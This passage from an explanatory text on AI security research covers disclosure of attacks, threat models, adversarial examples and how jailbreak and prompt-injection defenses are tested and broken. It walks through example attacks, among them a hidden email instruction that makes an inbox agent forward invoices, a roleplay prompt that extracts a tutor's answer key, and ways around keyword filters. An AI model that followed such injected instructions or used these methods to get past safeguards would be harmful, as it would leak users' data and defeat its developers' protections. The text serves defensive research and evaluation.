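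*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how critics of the decision to withhold GPT-2 also borrowed from security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that researchers who find software vulnerabilities often wait only about a month before publishing them. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that people could study the threat. They published the code and gave the larger weights to researchers who emailed them, then released the weights to everyone several months later.

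Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software was misleading. A software company can often fix a weakness within weeks, and the fix reaches users automatically. The problem with GPT-2 was that people tend to trust fluent writing, and no company could fix that. They also described criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

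Shevlane and Dafoe propose weighing what attackers gain from a publication against what defenders gain. Attackers gain most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use a discovery but not to have made it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new idea mainly helps experts who had not quite thought of it. Code helps people who understand the idea but can't easily implement it, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

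Defenders benefit from a publication only if they learn something new from it, an effective defense exists, and they can get people to adopt that defense. Big technology companies employ many researchers, so they might have had the idea anyway. Automatic detection may not be a very effective defense. When Grover's creators removed the fake articles that their detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the creators retrained the detector on many of them.

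Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion doesn't account for other benefits of openness, such as faster scientific progress, which could still justify publication.

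Their argument is about what people can do with a working model, and it is weaker for attacks on a hosted one. A software update can't stop readers from believing fake reviews, but the developer of a hosted tutor can at least add a filter. Such attacks are easier to defend against than misuse of GPT-2, but harder to fix than an ordinary software bug.

### The case against secrecy

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues that the AI community has more to learn from security. It starts with Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The paper accepts that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but objects to relying on secrecy, partly because it keeps outsiders from finding mistakes.

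They make a similar argument for publishing attacks. Hiding an attack leaves the weakness in place for others to find, while publishing it teaches other designers what to avoid.

Their main example is anonymized data. Companies including AOL and Netflix released records of what their users had done online, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some researchers had doubts, but the companies took the risk seriously only after others re-identified users. Organizations then became more careful about releasing data, and researchers developed differential privacy to protect individual records.

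Hall and colleagues favor disclosure in stages over publishing everything immediately, and recognize that AI raises some new difficulties, such as whom to warn when a model has memorized other people's data. On misuse, they point out that encrypted messaging helps criminals but also protects dissidents and journalists. The comparison works better for a general-purpose model than for a collection of jailbreaks, which far fewer people need for their own protection.

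The two papers disagree less than they first seem to. Kerckhoffs was advising system designers, who can follow his advice without researchers releasing tools that break their designs. The anonymization example also meets Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, because organizations could defend themselves effectively by no longer releasing the data. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often defenders can use what they read.

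### A set of prompts and a search program

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework favors withholding the 300 prompts that beat the homework tutor. Any pupil could use the prompts, and few would have found so many alone. The developer needs to see them, but the researchers can send them privately. Hall and colleagues would probably reply that publication lets other developers test their own tutors and outsiders check whether the first developer has fixed anything. Those are real benefits, but most can wait until the developer has blocked the prompts.

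The researchers could publish the success rate and a few example prompts with the paper, then release the rest once they no longer work. If the tutor is an open-weight model, the prompts will keep working on old copies, so the researchers have to weigh letting everyone check the result against the risk of permanent misuse. Publishing is still reasonable for a homework tutor, but it would be much harder to justify if the prompts got a model to help with a serious crime.

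The case for releasing the search program is stronger. The program works on any tutor, so no single developer can fix the problem, and the researchers probably can't identify everyone who needs to know about it. Other researchers need the program to test proposed defenses. A skilled attacker could rebuild it from the paper, so withholding the code would mainly stop less skilled people. Shevlane and Dafoe could object that if no good defense exists, defenders mostly benefit from the warning in the paper, while attackers can use the code for years. That objection should carry more weight as the possible damage increases.

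The difference between publishing a method and publishing its code is also shrinking. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained to replicate papers with the help of coding agents. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training. Agents still fail often, even with the original code, as the ICML checks show. But an attacker doesn't need to match a paper's numbers, and may be content with a program that works one time in five.

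### Partial and restricted release

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by releasing only part of an artifact, or by limiting who sees it. CCS encourages authors who can't share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), which tested 41 kinds of weakness in language models, published its prompts "in abstracted form" along with the rules for scoring the answers. Readers can see what sort of request each prompt made and what counted as a success. But if they write their own versions and get a different result, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or their prompts were worse.

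Showing reviewers the full set solves this problem for them, but later readers have to trust the reviewers. Reviewers and artifact evaluators also have different jobs. No IEEE S&P badge certifies that an artifact is safe to release, and a conference's ethics committee may never see the paper. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examines 1,388 code-containing artifacts from the four leading security conferences, argues that artifact evaluation should include security.

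Researchers can also give the full set to the developers whose models are at risk, as JailbreakBench did before its public release. This is practical when the attack affects five companies that researchers know how to contact, but less so when it affects an open-weight tutor that thousands of schools may have downloaded without telling anyone.

USENIX recommends storing sensitive artifacts in an archive such as Zenodo, which can keep files permanently and require people to request access. Authors must put everything else in a separate public archive. If they restrict harmless material as well, USENIX will withdraw its acceptance of the paper, which stops them from withholding untidy code by calling it dangerous.

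Restricted access depends on someone answering the requests. About 1% of the papers that Olszewski and colleagues examined offered code only on request, and the team waited months for some of it. A student at a little-known university may also find it harder to get approval than a researcher at a large company. Authors could reduce both problems by setting a date to open the archive to everyone. That would suit prompts that a developer has blocked, but not altered weights, which are just as easy to misuse years later.

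## Stating who the attacker is

Readers who have the code and prompts behind an attack can check whether it works, but to judge how much it matters, they also need to know who could use it. An attack that requires a copy of the model's parameters may be a serious threat to an open-weight homework tutor but harmless to one that runs only on its developer's servers. Security researchers therefore write a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, know and can do, and which parts of the system they can reach.

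### The parts of a threat model

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) divides a threat model for machine learning into the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. For example, a pupil's goal might be to get the answer key from an AI tutor. The pupil knows how the tutor usually replies but nothing about its parameters, and can type messages but can't alter the training data. The pupil's strategy is to ask the tutor to write a play in which a teacher reads out the key.

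Researchers often describe the attacker's knowledge with a color. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers use these terms inconsistently. Only some white-box attackers have the training data, and one team's gray-box attacker knew about as much as another team's white-box attacker. A sentence in one paper gives the attacker both "no access" and "API access" to the model. Apruzzese and colleagues would drop the colors and have researchers state, for each component of the system, how much the attacker knows about it and whether the attacker can read or change it.

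A clear threat model also helps readers notice what a paper leaves out. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) covers attackers who see only a model's replies and attackers who have its parameters. It doesn't let either kind of attacker retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer. But anyone who has the parameters could retrain the model to stop refusing, and would then have little need for clever prompts. The results for attackers who have the parameters are therefore more useful as a stress test than as a prediction of what they would do.

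### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Kerckhoffs's advice about military ciphers has become a general rule in security, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works, and should rely only on a secret that is easy to change, such as a key. A good bicycle lock resists a thief who has taken an identical lock apart, because the thief still doesn't have the key.

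For a defended model, this means assuming that the attacker knows the defense, which is why researchers test defenses with adaptive attacks. It is less clear what should count as the key. A white-box attacker knows the parameters as well as the design, so nothing is left to keep secret. Parameters are like a key because a company can keep them secret on its own servers, but it can't replace them quickly if they leak. An open-weight model's parameters can't serve as a key because they are already public.

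Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers. Of these, 24 were about defenses, and most of those assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge. Some researchers think testing a defense only against less informed attackers violates Kerckhoffs's principle. Apruzzese and colleagues still want researchers to run such tests, because companies are likely to face less informed attackers.

### The standard formula in machine learning

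Machine learning researchers have usually described the attacker with a formula. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same one, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers about defending models against adversarial examples. The attacker receives an input and looks for the small change that does the most harm:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

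Here x is the original input, such as a photograph stored as a list of brightness values, and y is the correct answer. The model is f, and δ is the list of changes the attacker adds to x. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse and that training is meant to reduce. The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest size δ may have, and p specifies the norm, the rule for measuring that size.

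Suppose a picture has three pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the attacker changes them by 0.1, −0.2 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change, 0.2. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, about 0.22. The ℓ0 norm is the number of altered pixels, 2. An attacker limited to 0.15 in the ℓ∞ norm couldn't make this change, but could alter every pixel of a much larger photograph by 0.15.

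The usual way to search for the worst change is projected gradient descent, which Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, write as:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L))

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change larger than ε back to ε (the "Clip"), and repeats. Calculating the gradient exactly requires the parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

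Researchers run the attack on a set of test pictures and report how many the model still gets right. This suited a field that compares methods by benchmark scores. Two teams that use the same pictures, norm and ε can compare their defenses with one number. Nobody has to relabel the altered pictures, because a small enough change can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the people who proposed this measure meant it as a toy problem. They chose it because it would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. This account is probably reliable, because one of those people, Ian Goodfellow, is also a co-author of the 2018 paper. The solutions mostly didn't carry over. The best defenses came from training models directly on the measure, and they didn't seem to protect against other kinds of change.

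### Attackers the formula leaves out

Under the formula, an attacker can know every parameter of the model but still can't choose the picture or make an obvious change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that an attacker might face and sorted them by what the attacker is free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None that the researchers found convincing |
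| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems ordinary | A television advertisement that sets off a voice assistant |
| Anything that delivers certain content | Spam, or a malicious program that must still run |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

The formula best matches the undetectable change, which is the only case without a convincing example. Even then, the match is poor. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but for most photographs it is a large change in any of the norms.

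Researchers often justified the formula with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over instead. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Car designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind also blows them down.

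An attacker can also change nothing and wait for the model to make a mistake. Many of the defenses that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made models less accurate on ordinary inputs, which would help this attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the best defense of the time for recognizing handwritten digits, which was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel. When they altered the background without limit but left the digit legible, the defended model failed every time. Drawing a random straight line across the picture often worked too, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. A company that heard the model was robust and used it to screen uploaded pictures would have been badly misled, although these results don't show that the defense failed at its original task.

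Goodfellow disagreed with part of the paper and added a separate view to it. Gilmer and the others argued that a model that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of mistakes matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Small changes found with gradients do well on all three, even if ordinary mistakes are far more common. Goodfellow also defended the study of small changes as basic research that might help security later. The others accepted basic research and mainly objected to researchers who presented it as security.

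### What the conferences ask for

USENIX Security now expects every paper on machine learning security to include a threat model. For the 2027 symposium, the threat model should cover the attacker, the threat surfaces, and the attack's generality and practicality. Threat surfaces are the parts of the system an attacker can reach, such as the learning algorithm or the software that prepares its inputs.

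The 2026 CCS call lists the same four elements in more detail. It asks for threat models that could plausibly occur in practice, and experiments that match the scenario in the introduction. It explains generality as an attack working across model architectures or families. Papers that present only "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes" are out of scope, which would presumably exclude a list of jailbreaks that happened to work at one particular time. Authors who believe their paper needs no threat model have to explain why.

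Generality and practicality can conflict. A prompt injection that works on a single popular email agent may be easy to carry out and put millions of people at risk, but it would be hard to show that it generalizes. Meanwhile, an attack that works slightly on twenty research models may not work on any product. The two conferences let reviewers decide how to weigh the two criteria.

NeurIPS reviewers use the same general criteria for every paper, and these are much less specific about attackers. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* also describes a submission checklist that draws on the code of ethics, but the code is about the harm research might do. Reviewers could give a paper a lower mark for significance if its attacker is implausible, though that probably depends on whether one of them knows enough about security to object.

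### The same faults in security papers

Like machine learning researchers, security researchers often study toy attackers rather than real ones. Apruzzese and colleagues read every paper on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS) from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 papers, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% used images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, which security teams handle every day. The experiments used benchmarks in 80% of the papers and a real system in only 20%. More than a quarter of the papers didn't mention costs.

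Apruzzese and colleagues don't regard any of these papers as wrong. One team can reasonably study how a neural network classifies pictures, but when most teams do so, nobody learns much about a bank's fraud detector, which may not use a neural network.

Eykholt and colleagues criticize one attack from USENIX Security 2023. In it, a hospital uses a model to flag staff who look at patients' records without good reason, and a nurse or doctor tries to hide one improper look among many innocent ones. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model and knows some or all of the access log. The log has 82,498 entries in a typical week, so someone who knew 30% of it would know about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would account for about 140 entries. Anyone who could obtain the other entries and the model would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the model altogether.

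In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some were about attacks on the models, and others used the models for security work such as finding bugs. In 47% of the papers, the researchers drew at least some conclusions about models they hadn't tested, often larger ones. The CCS rule on generality should discourage this, since researchers would have to run an attack on several families of models before claiming that it works on them.

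### What real attackers do and can reach

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe three cases from industry. The first is Facebook's system for stopping spam. It checks whether a script is doing the posting, then whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether it behaves unlike a normal user. The content classifier comes last, although researchers usually imagine it as the whole system. A spammer who gets blocked can't tell which layer was responsible. Many black-box attacks rely on sending a model thousands of slightly different inputs, which the first layer is meant to stop. One co-author worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, so this is an insider's description and not an independent test.

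The second case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages and sent them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The tricks were simple, such as an altered company name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) or a cropped picture (20). None looked like the product of a gradient calculation, though the researchers admit they can't be certain. They looked only at pages with uncertain results, so they would have missed any adversarial example that made the detector classify a fake page as genuine with high confidence.

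The third case is a 2021 competition to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, and by that measure the winners, a team of two, did best. But they finished on the last of the 42 days, while one person working alone finished by day 12 with 608 queries. The winners were partly waiting to see how their rivals did, so 42 days overstates how long the work took them. Still, a real phisher would probably rather send a few hundred more queries and start a month earlier.

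In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could access in their systems. Each of the six kinds of attack studied was possible against some of the systems. But only 4.1% of the participants had a system open to a white-box attack with adversarial examples, because few companies let outsiders have the model. When the attacker didn't need to have the model, the figure rose to 34.6%.

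They found a similar mismatch in the number of queries. In a survey of black-box attacks, most attacks with a limited query budget needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but fewer than 5% of the participants set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, so the mismatch matters mainly for systems with tight limits.

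Researchers who study poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training data, mostly assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of it. Yet 72% of the participants said that outsiders couldn't access any of their training data. Poisoning was still possible, because some of the data came from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it earlier, and 48% of participants had started from somebody else's model.

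We can learn little about chatbots from the survey, because it took place in mid-2023 and Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. If a company builds its product on an open-weight model, outsiders have most of what a white-box attacker needs, however well the company secures its own servers.

A shortage of known attacks is also weak evidence that few take place. Apruzzese and colleagues searched more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database for two terms researchers use for such attacks, and got two results for one and six for the other. But Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who build or supply data for models at companies. None monitored their models for attacks, and hardly any had tested a model against an attacker before releasing it, so an attack could easily have been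 mistaken for an ordinary error.

### One prompt injection, assessed twice

Suppose researchers test the model behind the inbox agent described earlier on 1,000 emails, each with a hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger. If the model follows the instruction 160 times, a typical machine learning paper would report a success rate of 16%.

That number applies only to the exact model they tested. Evertz and colleagues gave various OpenAI models a secret and tried 1,000 times to extract it from each. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the secret in 4.6% of the attempts, and the next version leaked it in 16.1%. For three versions of GPT-4o, the rate was between 0.1% and 1%. These models are all old, but naming a model without its version is still a problem. Evertz and colleagues found that 74% of papers didn't identify their models precisely enough for others to repeat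 the work.

A security reviewer would ask about the whole agent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, because the hidden instructions reach the model through the application around it. The attacker here can send emails but can't see the agent's replies. For the attack to work, each email must get past the spam filter, and the agent must have permission to send messages to strangers. If the user has to approve outgoing mail, they must also fail to notice anything wrong.

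The figures below are invented. In them, the spam filter stops half of the emails, and an attentive user catches nine out of ten bad requests.

| Situation | Chance that one email leaks the invoices |
|---|---|
| Model tested alone | 16% |
| Agent that can send mail freely | 8% |
| Agent that needs the user's approval | 0.8% |
| The same, but the attacker has practiced on a copy of the agent | 5% |

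The last row shows why Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful. An attacker who can sign up for the same agent can test emails in private and send only one that works every time. The attack's success rate against the model then rises from 16% to 100%, leaving only the filter and the user to stop it. The attacker might also learn to write emails that look innocent to both.

Logging lets the company limit how often an attacker can try, but it doesn't change the chance that a single email causes a leak. At 0.8% per email, someone who sends 100 emails has a 55% chance of at least one leak, if each attempt is independent. If the company spots the pattern in its logs and blocks the sender after five emails, the chance is about 4%. The attacker who has practiced still has about a 23% chance with five emails.

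A low success rate for the model alone can also be misleading. Suppose an agent sends mail without asking anyone, and its model obeys only one hidden instruction in 1,000. Even with the filter blocking half the leaks, an attacker who writes to a million inboxes could still expect about 500 to get through.

The two assessments suit different readers. The model's developer can use the 16% to compare one version with the next, but can't know how every customer has set up their agent. The table is more useful to the company that runs the agent, which can't retrain the model but can require approval. The table shows that this cuts the risk by a factor of ten, as long as users keep reading the requests.

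### Worst-case and realistic attackers

Researchers have good reasons to assume that an attacker knows everything about the system. A defense that stops such an attacker should also stop one who knows less, and it remains useful when attackers change their methods. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter built to catch the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time, but that filter didn't address whatever spammers tried next. Limited knowledge may not hinder attackers much, either. Apruzzese and colleagues cite Song and Mittal's work on attacks that reveal whether someone's data was used in training, where black-box attackers did almost as well as white-box ones.

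Worst-case tests don't tell a company what to fix first, though. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why anyone should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks that are more common already get past detection. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) turned this kind of question into a calculation in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Let A be a model's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy it would lose if made robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that none succeeds on the robust one, and that all errors are equally harmful. Making the model robust is then worthwhile only if z is less than A × p.

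For a model that is 95% accurate and receives one attack in every 100 inputs, A × p is 0.95%, so the robust version has to be at least 94.05% accurate. The winning defense in the competition that Lohn and Hoffman described lowered accuracy by far more, from 79% to 62%. Even if it had stopped every attack, by this formula more than a fifth of all inputs would have to be attacks before it was worth using.

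The answer depends heavily on the assumption about costs. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust version of the 95% model is worth having even at 86% accuracy. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference may be much greater, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad where nobody can recover it. They also initially leave out the cost of training, which makes robust models less attractive.

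Eykholt and colleagues complain instead that researchers judge attacks too leniently and defenses too harshly. An attacker practicing on a hosted model usually has to send it many strange queries, which a company could watch for. But the standard test gives the attacker unlimited private access to the model, so a defense that detects such queries gets no credit. Reviewers may then reject a paper about an inexpensive measure that would stop most real attackers.

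Apruzzese and colleagues think it appropriate for researchers to study attackers with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies to deal with the common threats first. Studying such attackers seems right, since designs leak and anyone can practice on an open-weight model or a product they can buy. However, the standard formula is not really a worst case, because the attacker knows every parameter but may only make tiny changes to a picture chosen by someone else.

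Realistic threat models also go out of date, and this may now happen faster. Phishers in 2022 blurred logos because it was easy and it worked, while calculating gradients took expertise they didn't have or didn't need. Coding agents can now do much of that expert work, so a company that ranked its threats a few years ago by how much effort each attack took should probably rank them again.

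## Claiming that a defense works

A threat model specifies which attacker a defense is meant to stop. The defense's inventors have to show that it stops that attacker, and the two communities expect different evidence. Machine learning researchers usually test a defense against a fixed set of known attacks and report how many succeed with and without it. Security researchers expect a defense to survive an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense.

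### A filter that passes its test

Suppose the developer of the homework tutor collects 50 jailbreaks from a pupils' forum, and 30 of them get the tutor to reveal its answer key. All 50 contain the words "answer key", so the developer adds a filter that rejects any message with those words. The success rate of the 50 jailbreaks falls from 60% to zero.

A pupil who has heard about the filter then submits a blank worksheet and asks the tutor to correct it, and the tutor fills in every answer. The filter also blocks a teacher who wants help writing an answer key for a different class. The test didn't measure wrongly blocked requests like this one.

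The score of zero was accurate for the 50 messages but a poor predictor of what pupils would do next. Fixed tests work well in most of machine learning because inputs such as photographs of cats don't change when somebody trains a better classifier, but pupils change their messages when they learn about a filter. The developer also has the harder job, since the developer has to stop every attempt and a pupil needs only one that works.

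### Broken defenses for image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses against adversarial examples, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. The papers argued that these defenses would hold even against an attacker who knew everything about the model. Athalye and colleagues tested each defense under its own paper's threat model, so they couldn't be accused of changing the assumptions about the attacker.

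Seven of the nine defenses relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients. The usual attack follows the gradient to find a harmful change to a picture. These seven made the gradient missing, random or useless, but the harmful changes still existed. The team approximated the gradient by other means and defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

One of the defenses randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defense, which its inventors had combined with adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), fell from 80% accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

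The two defenses that held up were both forms of adversarial training, and their inventors had made more modest claims. Athalye and colleagues recommended that researchers make claims specific enough for others to test, stating the model's accuracy, the largest change the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. They also wanted researchers to count a picture as safe only if the model gets it right under every attack they try. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the pictures, reporting them separately gives 50% accuracy for each, but an attacker who can use both will fool the model on every picture.

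Researchers took much of this advice. Almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then picked 13 defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers and defeated all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Many of the inventors had tested their defenses with an attack that beat an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all 13.

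Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so breaking 13 out of 13 isn't an estimate of how often published defenses fail. They also said that some of the techniques might be useful in another form. They practiced coordinated disclosure, though it was between academics, with no product to fix or users to protect. Before submitting, they contacted the inventors of every defense and offered them code or examples. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that team didn't reply.

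### Twelve defenses for language models

Researchers who moved on to language models repeated many of the same mistakes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. With adaptive attacks, the team succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team used several automated methods and also ran a competition with over 500 participants.

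| Defense | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the user's text from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
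| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A company choosing between these defenses by their published scores would have relied on differences that hardly mattered.

Nasr and colleagues thought that researchers were testing language model defenses even less rigorously than others had tested image defenses a decade earlier. They attributed this partly to a lack of good automated attacks. A simple program can find adversarial images better than any person can, but people are still very good at writing adversarial prompts. On a subset of the tests, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The team therefore recommended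 that researchers who propose a defense spend some time trying to break it by hand, and make it easy for others to try.

The team allowed itself plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all. Its results are therefore less useful for estimating how much computing power an attack would need. It also used different tests for different defenses, so the table can't be used to rank them.

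### Results from 2026

Defense papers now discuss adaptive attacks more often, but many researchers still test only against fixed ones. Zloczower (2026) and three co-authors surveyed 15 defenses meant to stop people from retraining a model until it no longer refuses. The defenses' inventors had largely tested them with fixed attacks. The survey found that all 15 hid the harmful behavior without removing it. This weakness is especially serious for open-weight models, which developers can't recall after release.

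*RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, is unusually careful about what it claims. It limits its claim to attacks chosen without knowledge of the defense. It also tested an adaptive attack, but in most cases the attack never had a partial success to learn from, so it couldn't improve. The paper says that a failed run is not evidence of robustness and leaves the question open, though it could have reported a success rate of zero.

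*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several existing defenses on a small open-weight model. The best fixed attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Attack success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were low for fixed attacks but as high as 50% for adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% against MetaSecAlign and 95% against MELON. The two studies used different models and attackers, and an adaptive success rate depends on the attacker's skill as well as the defense.

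In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured the effect of a more skilled attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent working on a task encounters a hidden instruction to do something unrelated. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the hidden instruction is to record a blood pressure reading. The researchers mostly chose harmless goals for the attacks so that the model couldn't pass just by recognizing a dangerous action. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario.

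Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the test, resisted in all 100 scenarios when each of three weaker Gemini models made 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after all 320. Against Argon, the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in only one scenario. On an older test, which reused successful attacks from a public competition, recent Gemini models had failed less than 1% of the time.

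The researchers switched off the protections that Google adds outside the model, so these figures overstate the risk to Google's customers. But they show how a result can go out of date even if the defense stays the same. With 150 attempts, none of the weaker attackers lowered Argon's score below about 97%, but another copy of Argon lowered it to 87%.

### One attempt and five hundred

Researchers often report an average success rate per attempt, but a determined attacker will try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 500 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A pupil could send the tutor 500 messages over a few evenings, and a script could send them in minutes.

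An average success rate also doesn't show how an attacker's successes are spread. Two tutors might each guard the answers to 100 questions. The first has a 1% chance of revealing an answer each time a pupil asks for it. The second always reveals the answer to question seven and never reveals the others. Averaged over all the questions, the pupil's success rate is 1% with either tutor. After 500 attempts at every question, the pupil will have about 99 answers from the first tutor and one from the second.

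Real attack attempts usually aren't independent of one another. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for adaptive prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent.

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
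| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Success rose more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some situations were much harder to attack than others. By the hundredth attempt, attacks had already succeeded in the easy situations, and the remaining ones resembled the 99 safe questions.

Attackers can also learn from earlier attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed than if the attempts were independent. In the Google experiment, Argon's attacks had succeeded in 13% of the scenarios after 150 attempts and 34% after 320. At a constant rate, the second figure would have been about 26%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could partly be chance, but it fits the researchers' observation that the attacking agents looked at each other's best results more often once they had used up their prepared ideas.

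Even if no attack succeeds in a test, some doubt about the defense remains. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that learned from its failures as it tried to extract secrets from models protected in nine ways. It made over 20,000 attempts, and all the protections that depended on the model's own behavior eventually failed. The only protection that didn't fail was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/n, which is 0.02% here. At that rate, an attacker who made another 15,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

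### Proving that small changes don't matter

A mathematical proof would remove the need to imagine every attack. Certified robustness means a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given input. Athalye and colleagues left two ICLR defenses out of their study because those defenses came with provable claims. If the proof is correct, a better search for attacks can't refute such a claim.

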